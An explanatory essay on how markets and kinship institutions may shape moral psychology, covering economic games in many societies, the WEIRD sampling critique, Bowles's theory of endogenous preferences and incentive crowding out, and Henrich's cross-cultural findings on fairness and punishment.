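# How markets and kinship institutions have shaped moral psychology

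## What it means to say that institutions shape moral psychology

Moral psychology is the motives, emotions and habits of judgment that people use to tell right from wrong and act accordingly. Societies share much of it, but some of it varies a good deal. Economists, anthropologists and psychologists have tried to trace part of that variation to markets and to how people organize their families.

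In the Dictator Game, a researcher gives someone a day's wage and asks how much of it to pass on to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say, and the game ends there. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports results from fifteen populations. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who forage and garden in the Bolivian Amazon, gave about a quarter of the money on average, while adults in Missouri gave nearly half. No population's average came close to zero, which is what people would have given if they cared only about money.

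The gap between the Hadza and the Missourians could come from differences in what they want, what they expect of other people, what they have learned to do with strangers and cash, or merely what they took the game to be about. To say that institutions shape moral psychology is to say that the rules people grew up under explain part of the gap, and that those rules changed the people as well as their options.

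### Institutions, norms, preferences and beliefs

An institution is a lasting set of rules and practices that structures how people deal with one another. Examples include markets and marriage systems that settle whom people may marry and whose house the couple will live in. A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, sustained by habit, approval or punishment. Most institutions consist partly of norms. A market, for example, needs money and usually some law, but also buyers and sellers who expect each other not to cheat at every chance.

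Preferences are what a person wants. For economists, these include moral wants, such as wanting a stranger to get a decent share. Beliefs are what a person takes to be true, including guesses about what others will do. A belief can change as soon as someone learns, for example, that the neighbors do not punish cheats. Preferences tend to change more slowly. One way they change is through cultural transmission, in which people learn values and practices from parents, peers and others.

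Henrich treats norms as local equilibria, patterns that persist because each person's best choice depends on what others do. Villagers benefit from sharing if most of their neighbors shun the stingy, but they have little reason to start sharing if nobody shuns them. Two villages of people with identical inborn dispositions could therefore settle into different habits and keep them for generations.

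### One honest shopkeeper

Suppose a customer in a small town overpays by ten dollars, and the shopkeeper runs down the street to return the money. Perhaps she would feel bad about keeping it. Perhaps she feels nothing and returns it because that is what people in the town do and expect. Or perhaps she has worked out that the customer will count his cash at home, talk to the neighbors, and cost her far more than ten dollars in lost trade.

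Write *g* for the money she could keep, *m* for her own discomfort at keeping it, *n* for the pull of local custom, *p* for the chance that someone finds out, and *L* for what she would then lose. She returns the money when

*m* + *n* + *pL* > *g*.

If *g* is ten dollars, a one-in-five chance of losing a hundred dollars' worth of trade is enough to make her honest even if *m* and *n* are both zero. The customer can't tell whether they are zero, because all he sees is a woman running after him with his money.

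The terms change at different speeds when her circumstances change. If the same shopkeeper moves to an airport shop, where few customers come back and none of them know each other, *pL* drops to almost nothing on the first day. The influence of custom weakens more gradually, as she learns what airport shops do. Any discomfort she had stays with her. So an institution can change conduct immediately without changing anyone's character, and a study that records only conduct will not show whether character has changed too.

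Over a lifetime, a norm that people first followed because others enforced it can become a motive of their own, a process called internalization. A child whose parents and neighbors scold people who cheat may at first fear being scolded and later come to dislike cheating itself. Henrich's argument that norms and institutions have recalibrated human psychology for life among strangers depends in large part on internalization.

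In his trade manual, first published in 1704, Samuel Ricard credits commerce with teaching men to be honest and prudent, but concedes that a merchant may only look decent, "for fear of damaging his credit standing." The economist Albert Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, quotes the passage as the most detailed account he could find of how trade improves people, and remarks that the improvement involved a bit of hypocrisy.

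Experimenters try to design games that separate the motives. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing, so a generous offer may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of refusal. The Dictator Game is similar, but the second player cannot refuse, so Henrich regards it as the purer measure of inner motive. He still considers it a serious concern that players may doubt they are anonymous or care what the experimenter thinks of them.

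Baumard and Sperber (2010) raised a more awkward objection in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*. They suggested that people in different societies may interpret the game differently, so the results need not reveal any deep psychological difference. Being handed a day's pay by a stranger is odd anywhere, and one player may see it as a windfall to enjoy while another sees a test of character. If Baumard and Sperber are right, a low offer is weaker evidence than it seems of how the Hadza treat strangers in ordinary life. Institutions could still matter, since people presumably learn what cash and anonymity mean from the dealings they grow up with. Henrich's own reading is fairly close to this, since he thinks players who know nothing about each other fall back on the local norm for dealing with people outside lasting relationships.

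### What could connect an institution to a conscience

*Reconnecting Morality with Political Economy*, by the economist Benjamin Enke (2025), gives the usual reason for expecting institutions and morality to be connected. Morality, on this view, helps people cooperate where each would otherwise be tempted to cheat, and which morality is useful depends on whom they need to cooperate with. People whose living depends on a large extended family benefit from being loyal to it, while those who depend on dealings with strangers benefit from treating strangers fairly. In a separate review of the research, Enke describes an emerging consensus that moral differences between groups are partly functional in this economic sense.

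Moral psychology also shapes institutions. Enke stresses that moral values affect voting and policy. Henrich made a similar point about medieval Europe in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2020): as small monogamous households became the norm, lawmakers wrote laws around individuals and their intentions, and people who grew up under those laws became more individualist in turn. This two-way influence makes it hard to establish causes. If market towns have fairer residents, trade may have made them fair, or fair-minded people may have found it easier to trade. A correlation is consistent with both explanations, and much of the later research is designed to tell them apart.

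### WEIRD people and human nature

For years, most researchers who ran these games largely left institutions out of their explanations. Their subjects were mostly students in industrialized countries, who behaved much alike in the Ultimatum Game. They typically offered 40 to 50% of the money and often refused offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, economists were citing such results as evidence of universal, evolved motives.

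In 2000 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and two colleagues tried to explain the pattern with an evolutionary model. When they modeled the game as people play it in the laboratory, the model wrongly predicted that players would make low offers and accept them. When they let players know how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds, offers and refusals rose to the levels seen among students. They concluded that humans evolved a sense of fairness suited to situations where reputation matters, and that people apply it even in one-off games where reputation is not at stake.

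*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) showed how much the results of the ultimatum game depended on using students as subjects. In some of the smallest societies, people made low offers and did not refuse them, which is roughly what the model predicted before Nowak added reputation. If the modelers had been Tsimane and had only Tsimane results to explain, they would have had no reason to add reputation, and their theory of human nature would have failed in Missouri.

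The same article introduced the label WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. It cited a count of subjects in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Western industrialized countries, which held 12% of the world's population, supplied 96% of the subjects, and the United States alone supplied 68%. In the leading journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates in psychology courses. The narrow sampling matters more because these subjects were near the edge of the human range on many measures. Some other groups were near the edge too. For example, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, who buy only about a quarter of their calories, made higher average offers in the Ultimatum Game than the Americans did.

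Evidence that populations differ does not explain why they differ. Henrich and colleagues took no position on causes in that article, and they allowed for social learning, direct effects of the environment on a developing mind, and genes. Their example of the Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates the second possibility. In the illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion. The anthropologists and psychologists who collected the data in the 1960s suspected that exposure to the right-angled corners of carpentered rooms caused the illusion. Nobody teaches children to see it. If something similar happens with fairness, institutions could shape people's sense of what is fair without any lesson from parents or priests.

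The label WEIRD sounds like a compliment. Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?* quotes the anthropologist Greg Downey, who complained that it singles out traits Westerners already like in themselves. He proposed MYOPICS instead, for a list that includes materialist, self-obsessed and isolated. Splitting money evenly with a stranger and standing by a cousin are both moral achievements, but the Dictator Game measures only the first. Work on American charity by Enke and three co-authors gives a sense of the trade-off. Districts that rank high on moral universalism, which means giving strangers the same moral weight as kin and fellow group members, give more to faraway causes and less to local ones. Enke regards these districts as generous to different people rather than more generous.

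### The old dispute over commerce

The idea that markets change character is much older than the experiments. In 1748 Montesquieu wrote that commerce "polishes and softens" barbaric ways. Part of his reasoning, reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu thought that commerce improves manners*, was that trade had spread knowledge of how other nations live and so worked against prejudice.

In his lectures on jurisprudence, reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *Part II: Of Police*, Adam Smith argued that dependence on a master corrupts people and that commerce frees them from it by offering better wages. As evidence, he noted that capital crimes were more common in Edinburgh than in Glasgow, where hardly anyone kept more than one servant. He added that nobody would rob travelers on the highway if he could earn a better living honestly. A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, and the remark about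 robbers concerns incentives. A robber who takes a job because it pays better has changed his conduct, but perhaps not his moral psychology.

In the *Communist Manifesto* and other early writings, Marx and Engels described capitalism as reducing love, family and patriotism to money relations. Conservatives in England had much the same worry in the 1730s. Later writers went further and argued that markets need the honesty and trust inherited from older societies, but use them up and cannot replace them.

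Hirschman sorted such views under three labels: civilizing, destructive and feeble. Montesquieu's camp held the first view and Marx's the second. Writers who held the third blamed capitalism for being too weak to clear away what came before it, as when German liberals failed to dislodge the aristocracy after 1848. Hirschman also found a fourth position, the reverse of the feeble one, in the political scientist Louis Hartz, who thought the United States had suffered from having no feudal past to push against. The last two positions get less attention in debates about markets and virtue, but their idea that old institutions can go on affecting people long after new ones have arrived matters for research on kinship.

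Hirschman himself guessed that commerce builds trust and erodes it at the same time, so that the moral basis of a market society is constantly depleted and replenished. That seems sensible, though it predicts very little until someone measures both effects. Fourcade and Healy, in *Moral Views of Market Society*, still found the three views in later scholarship, both as theories about markets and as moral judgments on them. Kanitsar (2023), in *Putting Morals into Economics*, describes how economists returned to moral questions through behavioral and experimental work after leaving them to other disciplines for decades. He warns that their version of morality is narrow and mostly concerns what individuals do to correct the failings of markets.

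McRorie (2026), in *Markets and Moral Formation*, argues that the two camps in the debate over whether "the market" is good for character have talked past each other because they relied on anecdote and on disputed philosophical descriptions of exchange. She would instead ask under what conditions particular markets help or harm character. Reputation, for instance, encourages sellers to behave decently when buyers care how sellers behave, can observe it and can take their business elsewhere. A small-town shopkeeper works under those conditions, but an airport shopkeeper mostly doesn't.

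The dispute also bears on a proposal that AI systems should serve the values people held before AI could influence them. Those values would be the baseline for measuring later influence. But if either Montesquieu or Marx was even partly right, markets had already shaped those values, and if Henrich is right about the medieval Church, so had marriage rules. A baseline from before AI would therefore exclude AI's influence but not the influence of earlier institutions.

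## Samuel Bowles's theory of how economic institutions change preferences

Montesquieu and Marx wrote a lot about the effects of commerce on character, but much less about what causes them. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) criticized most writers on the subject for assuming that an economy somehow gets the values that suit it, and he found even the classics "surprisingly bereft of causal arguments." He tried to supply the missing causes by naming five ways institutions might produce endogenous preferences, which are preferences that come partly from the institutions people live under.

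Bowles uses "preference" broadly to mean any lasting reason for behavior that, together with a person's beliefs and abilities, accounts for what she does in a given situation. A person may avoid pork because she dislikes the taste or because her religion forbids it, and both reasons count as preferences. Habits, addictions, disgust, and ways of interpreting a situation also count, but beliefs do not. Bowles strictly requires that a preference continue to explain behavior outside the setting where the person acquired it. A shopkeeper who learned honesty in a small town has acquired a preference only if she is still honest to some degree in other places, such as an airport.

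Economists mostly ignore how economic institutions change preferences. Bowles traces the omission to Thomas Hobbes, who proposed to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, already grown. Bowles concedes that there are good reasons to assume fixed preferences, though he doesn't accept that the assumption is realistic. It gives economists a common starting point and reflects a healthy distrust of governments that want to re-engineer people's minds. It also prevents lazy explanations, since anyone who lets tastes change freely can explain any purchase by saying that the buyer came to want it.

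If institutions change preferences, policies become harder to judge. Economists usually call a policy good if it gives people more of what they want. Suppose a village replaces its volunteer fire crew with a paid one, and twenty years later the villagers think volunteering is for fools. The change may be a loss by their old preferences but a gain by their new ones. Bowles also argues that because honesty and generosity benefit people who never signed a contract for them, how people acquire these traits is a public matter, much as schooling is. And a reform that makes contracts more complete could backfire if it weakens the trust that people still need wherever contracts have gaps. He acknowledges that such an economics would have to face the old liberal reluctance to rank some people's ends above others'.

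### Five routes from an economy to a preference

Markets influence how people see the choices they make. Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues had people play two versions of the Ultimatum and Dictator Games. In one, the proposer was chosen at random, and the instructions described the task as dividing ten dollars. In the other, players won the proposer's role by doing well on a trivia quiz, and the instructions described an exchange. Proposers offered significantly less in the market-like version of both games. All the players came from the same pool, so the market framing presumably brought out a selfishness they already had. Bowles thought that choices made under such a frame might become habits outside it, but he knew of no evidence that they do.

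Pay can also change how much people like doing something. William Upton studied 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, some of whom were offered money. The offer made people with a strong record of giving substantially less likely to donate. It had a small positive effect on those with a weak record, but this could have been due to chance. The usual explanation is that people want to feel they are acting by their own choice, and payment weakens that feeling. Close supervision and imposed deadlines seem to weaken it too, so Bowles did not treat this as a case against markets in particular. He thought the wide choice that markets offer might even strengthen people's sense of self-determination.

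Institutions affect norms by changing how much people benefit from a good reputation. In Thailand, wholesale rice buyers can check the quality when they buy, so they trade with almost anyone. Nobody can judge the quality of raw rubber at that point, so rubber buyers stay with sellers they trust. Where a contract covers everything that matters, a reputation for honesty takes effort to build and brings little benefit, so Bowles expected fewer people to acquire one.

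The work people do influences their values and behavior outside the job. Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who used their own judgment at work also valued independence more in their children. Independent men may look for independent jobs, but when Kohn's group followed some workers over time and estimated the influence in both directions, they still found an effect of the job on the man. Such estimates depend on statistical assumptions, but a Swedish study also found that workers whose jobs became more passive between 1968 and 1974 became more passive in their leisure and politics.

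Finally, an economy can alter how values get from one generation to the next. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that they could predict fairly well, from the way a society got its food, whether parents pressed children toward obedience or toward self-assertion. Markets played little part in most of these societies. Bowles suspected that in modern ones the bigger change was mass schooling, which hands children over to strangers who all teach much the same thing. That gives conformity more influence, and he included it in a model of how traits spread. A population stops changing when

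*ασ*(*x* − *k*) = (1 − *α*)*D*.

Here *x* is the share of people with some trait, *k* is the share at which copying the crowd favors neither having the trait nor lacking it, *σ* is how strongly copying the crowd favors one or the other at other shares, *α* is the weight learners give to how common a trait is rather than how successful it is, and *D* is how much worse off the trait leaves the people who have it. If learners copy only success, *α* is zero and a mixed population can settle only where *D* is zero. If *α* is above zero, a trait can survive because it is common, even if it leaves people worse off.

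### A model of repeated exchange

A simple model shows how economic institutions could change preferences by changing norms. Two people can each choose to help the other. When one helps, the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3, so if both help, each gains 2. But if they meet only once, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

Now let the pair meet again with probability *δ* after each meeting. A conditional cooperator helps at first and keeps helping until the partner refuses, and then stops for good. Two conditional cooperators can expect 1/(1 − *δ*) meetings and so earn 2/(1 − *δ*) each. Someone who refuses from the start gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Conditional cooperation therefore resists defection when

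2/(1 − *δ*) > 3, which means *δ* > 1/3.

The threshold is the cost of helping divided by its benefit, so cheap and valuable favors survive on fewer repeat meetings.

Suppose that after each purchase a customer has a four-in-five chance of needing to buy again. In a village with one shop, the chance that she returns to the same shop, *δ*, is 0.8, and dealing honestly is worth 10 to the shopkeeper against 3 for cheating. If she moves to a town and picks at random among *n* identical shops each time, *δ* falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2*n*). With eight shops it is one-third, and honest dealing is worth the same as cheating. With twenty it is one-sixth, and honest dealing is worth only 2.4, less than the 3 from cheating. As at the airport shop, shopkeepers can start cheating without becoming greedier. Real customers return to shops that treat them well, which raises *δ*, so the model applies best where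 buyers can't tell sellers apart or don't try.

Gossip can replace repeat meetings in keeping traders honest. Let *w* be the chance that a trader makes another deal with anybody, and *q* the chance that the new partner has heard about past cheating and refuses to help. An honest trader earns 2/(1 − *w*) over a career and a habitual cheat earns 3(1 − *qw*)/(1 − *w*), so honesty earns more when *qw* is above 1/3. If *w* is 0.8, about 42% of new partners have to hear about the cheating. Courts can keep traders honest without gossip or repeat meetings, because a trader who expects a fine of more than 1 for cheating does better by helping, even with someone he will never see again.

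Bowles considered another way for helpers to prosper, which is to interact mostly with each other. Even if no pair meets twice, helpers do better than refusers as long as their chance of being paired with a helper exceeds a refuser's chance by more than a third. Villages and ethnic networks produce that kind of sorting. Open markets, which anyone can enter or leave easily, tend to undo it.

Cooperation is easier to lose than to regain. A lone helper among refusers loses 1 each time he meets someone new, so general refusal is stable at any *δ*. With random pairing, conditional cooperators do better than refusers only if they make up more than an eighth of the population when *δ* is 0.8, or more than half when *δ* is 0.5.

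So far this is a model of incentives. It becomes a theory of preferences if people act on traits such as a conscience or a habit of cheating, rather than on calculation, and others copy the traits that succeed. The thresholds then determine which traits spread. But people who simply calculated their payoffs would behave the same way at the same thresholds, so we can't conclude from the model alone that anyone's preferences have changed.

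### Culture and institutions moving each other

People's values also affect which institutions they develop. In an example Bowles takes from the economic historian Avner Greif, the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean relied on their own community to keep each other honest. The Genoese were too individualistic for that, so they had reason to develop enforcement by outside authorities, which proved more successful in the long run. High trust can go with loose contracts and low trust with strict ones, and each pairing tends to reinforce itself. A shock might move a society from one pairing to the other fairly quickly.

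Bowles (2011), in *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?*, turned this into a model with two variables, the extent of markets and the level of civic virtue. Virtue here includes honesty, fair treatment, and willingness to pay taxes or make some sacrifice to help others. He assumes that more market exchange lowers virtue. He also assumes that less virtue leads to more market exchange, because markets function better among selfish people than families, partnerships or bureaucracies do. For instance, a firm that can't rely on its workers without close supervision may buy a part instead of making it.

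A made-up example illustrates why the combination matters. Let *v* be virtue, *m* the extent of markets and *T* the strength of traditional institutions such as churches and extended families, with *v* = *T* − *m*/2 and *m* = 10 − *v*. If *T* is 8, the society settles at a virtue of 6 and a market extent of 4. If *T* falls to 7, virtue settles at 4 and markets at 6. Losing one unit of tradition lowers virtue by two, because the first drop in virtue brings in more markets, which lower virtue again. If markets also erode tradition over time, the decline continues. Bowles adds a version with curved lines, in which a little more erosion eliminates the high-virtue equilibrium and virtue collapses. He acknowledges that nobody has the centuries of data needed to test such a model directly.

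### When incentives weaken moral motives, and when they strengthen them

Experiments can test the assumption that market-like incentives weaken moral motives. The social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed in 1971 that paying for blood would do this, and economists mostly didn't believe him. Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 51 relevant experiments. The published version, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), covers 50, with more than 26,000 subjects from 36 countries.

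Bowles asks whether the effects of incentives and moral motives simply add up. Crowding out means that an incentive achieves less than it would if people's moral motives stayed as they were, and crowding in means that it achieves more. An incentive can therefore have its intended effect and still crowd out moral motives. In one experiment, German students contributed to a common pot, in some rounds with a bonus for the top contributor. Without a bonus, purely selfish players would have contributed 25 units, but the students contributed 37. With a large bonus, selfish players would have contributed 50. The students would have contributed 62 if their generosity had stayed the same, but they contributed 53. The bonus raised their contributions by 16 units, but it cut the amount they gave beyond the selfish level from 12 units to 3.

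Sometimes the incentive has the opposite of its intended effect. When six day care centers in Haifa began fining parents who picked up their children late, the share of late parents more than doubled. Lateness did not change at the centers without a fine.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sort the fifty experiments by probable mechanism. About half involve framing, in which an incentive makes self-interest seem appropriate. In 29%, people may have learned something bad about the person who imposed the incentive, and in 25% the incentive may have offended their sense of autonomy. Some experiments fall into more than one group, and the sorting depends partly on judgment.

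Crowding in shows up in 31% of cases. In a game about sharing a natural resource, Colombian villagers took 44% less than selfish players would have when there was no fine. Under a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine made almost no further difference, so the fine seems to have served as a reminder that overuse harms everyone.

People appear to respond more to the message an incentive conveys than to its size. In a German experiment, investors sent money to a partner and could threaten to fine the partner for returning too little. Partners returned less when threatened, and more when an investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Investors who chose not to threaten a fine earned 50% more than those who did. Kranton (2019), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, reviews Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, which recommends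 combining incentives with moral appeals. She argues that economists will have to study local institutions before they can tell which combinations work.

Most of this evidence concerns passing reactions. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own diet to explain how these differ from changes in preferences. Both began eating a lot of pasta after moving to Italy. The move changed their preferences if they keep eating pasta after they go home, but only their situation if they go back to potatoes and arepas. Only 18% of the experiments show any sign of a lasting change. In one of these, Swiss students who had played under an incentive scheme contributed 26% less after it ended than students who had never experienced it. But the experiments last a few hours at most, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes admit that other explanations are generally possible. They also point out that the games were about sharing,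 where there is plenty of generosity to crowd out, so we can infer little from the results about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

### Whether liberal society lives off tradition

Bowles uses the term "parasitic liberalism thesis" for the old charge that markets use up the virtues they inherit. He finds versions of it in writers as different as Edmund Burke, Friedrich Hayek and Jürgen Habermas. He defines a liberal society as one with extensive markets, the rule of law, equal political rights, tolerance, and few barriers based on birth. He formalizes the thesis in his two-variable model and thinks crowding out is real, but he still rejects the thesis's conclusion.

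The thesis implies that liberal societies should have less civic virtue than others, but they appear to have more. Bowles cites the higher offers in market-integrated small-scale societies and a public goods game that students played in cities from Boston to Muscat. When players could pay to punish each other, contributions were highest in Boston, Copenhagen, two Swiss cities and Nottingham, and they correlated with the rule of law at 0.53. Without punishment, students in Muscat and Samara contributed more than those in Boston. Punishment changed the ranking because in some cities players also punished generous contributors, and low contributors did not give more after being fined.

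Bowles suggests that the thesis overrates tradition. Where lineages keep order among their own members, punishment by an outsider may count as an offense that calls for retaliation. In liberal societies, people grow up with strangers as teachers, police and judges, and may accept a fine from a stranger as fair criticism. He says that no one has yet tested this hypothesis.

Bowles is more definite about the rule of law, which protects people from the worst that strangers can do. In his exchange game, two honest traders get 4 each. If one robs the other, the robber gets 3 and the victim 0, and if both try to rob, each gets 2. A trader does better by being honest only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. If courts leave the victim with 1 and the robber with 2, that threshold drops to one-third. A trader who thinks the partner is as likely to rob as to trade would therefore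 rob without the courts and trade with them. In his revised model, the rule of law, schooling by strangers and social mobility can raise virtue by more than markets lower it.

This is a good answer to the claim that liberal societies must erode their own virtue, though it doesn't establish what sustains that virtue. Bowles acknowledges that his correlations can't show causes, and that markets could still be doing harm that other institutions offset. He would expect less virtue where markets are extensive and those institutions are weak, and mentions that Swedes trust each other more than Americans do, which is suggestive but only one comparison. He also denies that his argument supports leaving markets alone, because people who choose a market solution for their own convenience ignore its effect on everyone's values, much as a polluter ignores the harm its smoke does to others.

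### The case for fixed tastes

Bowles's exchange game does not require preferences to change. The courts make traders honest by changing what each stands to lose and what each expects of the other. Many economists would explain most of his other evidence in the same way. Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, describe the standard view as one in which society affects people's options, through prices and rules, but not their wants. George Stigler and Gary Becker summarized it in 1977 as the principle that there is no disputing about tastes. The view is appealing because options and beliefs are easier to observe than wants. But Becker did not follow it strictly. Bowles quotes his 1995 complaint that American welfare payments corrupted the values children learn.

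On this reading, the parents in Haifa had worried that lateness was a serious offense, and they concluded from the small fine that it wasn't. Kohn's factory workers taught their children obedience because they expected the children to need it at work. The town shopkeeper cheats because the customer won't return.

Removing an institution and seeing whether the conduct persists is not a conclusive test of whether the institution changed people's preferences. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the centers dropped the fine, but a parent who has learned from a fine that lateness is a minor matter doesn't forget it when the fine ends. Better evidence would come from people under different institutions who act differently even when they know exactly what others will do. A study of Swiss and American bicycle messengers comes close. They played a game in which the second player moves after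 seeing the first player's move. When the first player had cooperated, messengers who worked for performance pay were 12 to 15% more likely to defect, though the game had no obvious connection with their jobs. The researchers limited the comparison to messengers who were unlikely to have chosen their employer for its pay system, but only randomly assigning people to pay systems would rule out that explanation.

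Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a preference. Bowles includes the way a person reads a situation, which a stricter economist would call a belief. Hoff and Stiglitz describe a man with an honest self and a less honest one, who takes a job at a bank where cheating clients is normal. At first only certain cues bring out the dishonest self, but after some years many do. Whether his tastes have changed or only his habits of interpretation, he will probably behave worse in his next job than he did before joining the bank.

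If institutions form preferences, some differences in conduct should remain among people who face the same anonymous choice for the same stakes, whereas if tastes are fixed, the differences should shrink once people understand the rules and know what to expect of others. Comparing individuals within one society could miss part of the effect, because people learn from everyone around them. For example, the anthropologist Robert Edgerton found that farmers in a mostly herding tribe valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in farming tribes. Bowles therefore recommended in 1998 that researchers run the same economic games in whole societies with different economies, including some with hardly any markets.

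## Economic games in small-scale societies with more and less market trade

Twelve field researchers carried out the comparison that Bowles had recommended in 1998, and he helped report the results. They ran the same games with whale hunters, herders, gardeners and foragers on five continents. A second round with better measures followed in 2010. Most later work on markets and fairness cites one of these rounds, and researchers still disagree about what the games measure.

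### The rules of the three games

In each game, players divide money with a partner from their own community whose identity they never learn. Each pair plays once.

In the Dictator Game, Player 1 alone decides how to split the money, while in the Ultimatum Game Player 2 can refuse the offer and leave both of them with nothing. A Player 2 who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a Player 1 who expected this would offer the smallest amount the rules allow. In the 2010 round, Player 2 had to say, before hearing the actual offer, whether they would accept each possible offer in steps of 10%, so the researchers could learn that someone would have refused 20% even if nobody offered it.

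The Third-Party Punishment Game adds a bystander to the Dictator Game. Suppose Player 1 has $100 to divide and Player 3, the bystander, has $50. Player 1 keeps $90 and gives $10 to Player 2. If Player 3 does nothing, the three go home with $90, $10 and $50. But Player 3 can spend $10, a fifth of his money, to make Player 1 lose $30, and then they go home with $60, $10 and $40. Neither Player 2 nor Player 3 gains money from the punishment, so a Player 3 who cared only about money would never pay for it. Player 3 too decides in advance, choosing whether to punish each possible offer.

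Refusals and fines tell the researchers how much people will give up to punish a low offer.

### The first round: whalers, foragers and gardeners

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* that students in different countries made similar offers, but that researchers needed to test very different subjects to learn whether the pattern was universal.

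*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported on fifteen small-scale societies where people played the Ultimatum Game for a day or two's wages. The lowest average offer was 26% of the stake, among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, and the highest was 58%, among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. There was no society where people played as if they cared only about money. According to *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a 2026 paper, studies since then have consistently failed to find people who play that way.

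Refusals varied as much as offers did. More than three-quarters of the 21 Machiguenga offers were below 30%, yet players refused only one. The Hadza of Tanzania refused about a quarter of all offers. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players turned down offers above half nearly as often as low ones.

To explain the differences between groups, the researchers ranked the societies by market integration, which is how much people relied on market exchange in daily life, and by payoffs to cooperation, which is how much people gained by producing things with others outside the family. The Lamelara ranked high on payoffs to cooperation because they go to sea in large canoes with crews of a dozen or more and have to divide the catch. The Machiguenga and the Tsimane of Bolivia ranked lowest, since each family supports itself almost alone. Average offers rose by similar amounts with each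 ranking, and the two rankings together accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers.

Henrich and colleagues suspected that players faced with an unfamiliar game looked for something similar in their own lives. In New Guinea, accepting a large gift makes a person indebted and subordinate to the giver, which would explain why players refused generous offers. Hadza hunters share meat widely but often reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism, and they made low offers, many of which were refused. Aché hunters in Paraguay leave their kill at the edge of camp, often claiming to have caught nothing, and others find it and share it out. In the game, 94% of Aché players offered more than 40%, although none refused an offer. The Orma of Kenya recognized a game about contributing to a common pot as a *harambee*, their name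 for a village collection to build a school or a road, and gave 58% of their money.

Each of these parallels is convincing on its own, but the researchers drew them after seeing the results, and a detailed enough description of any society will include some custom that fits. The rankings also depended on the researchers' judgment, and two predictors can fit fifteen averages fairly well by chance. Both problems were reasons to run a second round that measured market integration instead of ranking it.

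### The second round: counting bought calories

In the 2010 study, Henrich and his colleagues ran the three games with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, five of which had taken part before. Not every population played all three games. The stake was one day's local wage, and players received another fifth of that for showing up. The researchers drew random samples of adults, explained the rules to each person individually, and tested everyone's understanding before play.

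The researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The Hadza bought none of their calories and the Au 1%, while people in Accra and rural Missouri bought all of theirs. The researchers averaged this share across each community, partly to smooth out random day-to-day variation and partly because they regard a norm as something a community has, regardless of what any one household buys.

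They then used regression to estimate how much offers changed with the share of calories bought, holding constant other factors including age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size, community size, and whether the player followed Islam or Christianity. For each additional percentage point of calories bought, the offer rose by 0.17 points in the Dictator Game, 0.098 in the Ultimatum Game and 0.11 in the Third-Party Punishment Game.

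Two of the populations illustrate what these numbers mean. The Tsimane bought 7% of their calories, and the Sanquianga, who fish in the mangrove forests of Colombia, bought 82%. The difference is 75 points, so the predicted difference in Dictator offers is

0.17 × (82 − 7) = 12.75,

or about 13% of a day's wage. The same difference in market integration predicts about 7 points in the Ultimatum Game and 8 in the Third-Party Punishment Game. The Dictator estimate has a standard error of 0.035, which means that anything from about 8 to 18 points would be consistent with the data. It also treats the two populations as alike in everything else. All the Tsimane players but only 84% of the Sanquianga players reported following a world religion, and taking this into account lowers the prediction by about a point.

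Across the fifteen populations, average market integration and average Dictator offers had a correlation of 0.72. Market integration accounted for 52% of the variation in average offers, which ranged from 26 to 47% of the stake. With only fifteen data points, the correlation is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.0), but even a correlation of 0.4 would be substantial.

### Larger communities punish more

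Willingness to punish followed a different pattern. The researchers recorded the lowest offer, up to half the money, that each player who could punish would leave unpunished. A player who punished no offers scored 0, and one who punished only offers of 0% and 10% scored 20.

The best predictor of this score was community size, which ranged from 20 to 4,600 people. With market integration and the other factors held constant, the statistical model predicted that the most common score in a community of 50 people would be zero. In a community of 5,000, it would be 50, meaning that players punished anything short of an even split. The researchers left Accra out of this analysis because they had sampled workplaces there and had no comparable figure for community size.

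Henrich and his colleagues had expected this result. Gossip keeps people honest only if enough of their future partners hear it, and in a large community most of them don't. Large communities therefore need another way to keep order, such as ordinary people being willing to punish strangers at their own expense. The logarithm of community size predicted punishment better than size itself, which fits this explanation because, in theory, gossip loses its power roughly logarithmically as a community grows.

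Market integration did not predict more punishment in either game. In the Ultimatum Game it was associated with slightly less punishment, but only when the model also included community size. So people can share fairly where hardly anyone punishes. *Experimenting with Social Norms* (2014), the book about the second round, describes such villages in Fiji's Yasawa Islands, where most players would have accepted an offer of zero.

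Adding a punisher to the Dictator Game usually lowered the average offer, and the 2010 paper left open why. The drop resembles the crowding out that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes described, in which the threat of a fine makes self-interest seem appropriate. But the punisher might also have lowered offers by changing what players thought the game was about.

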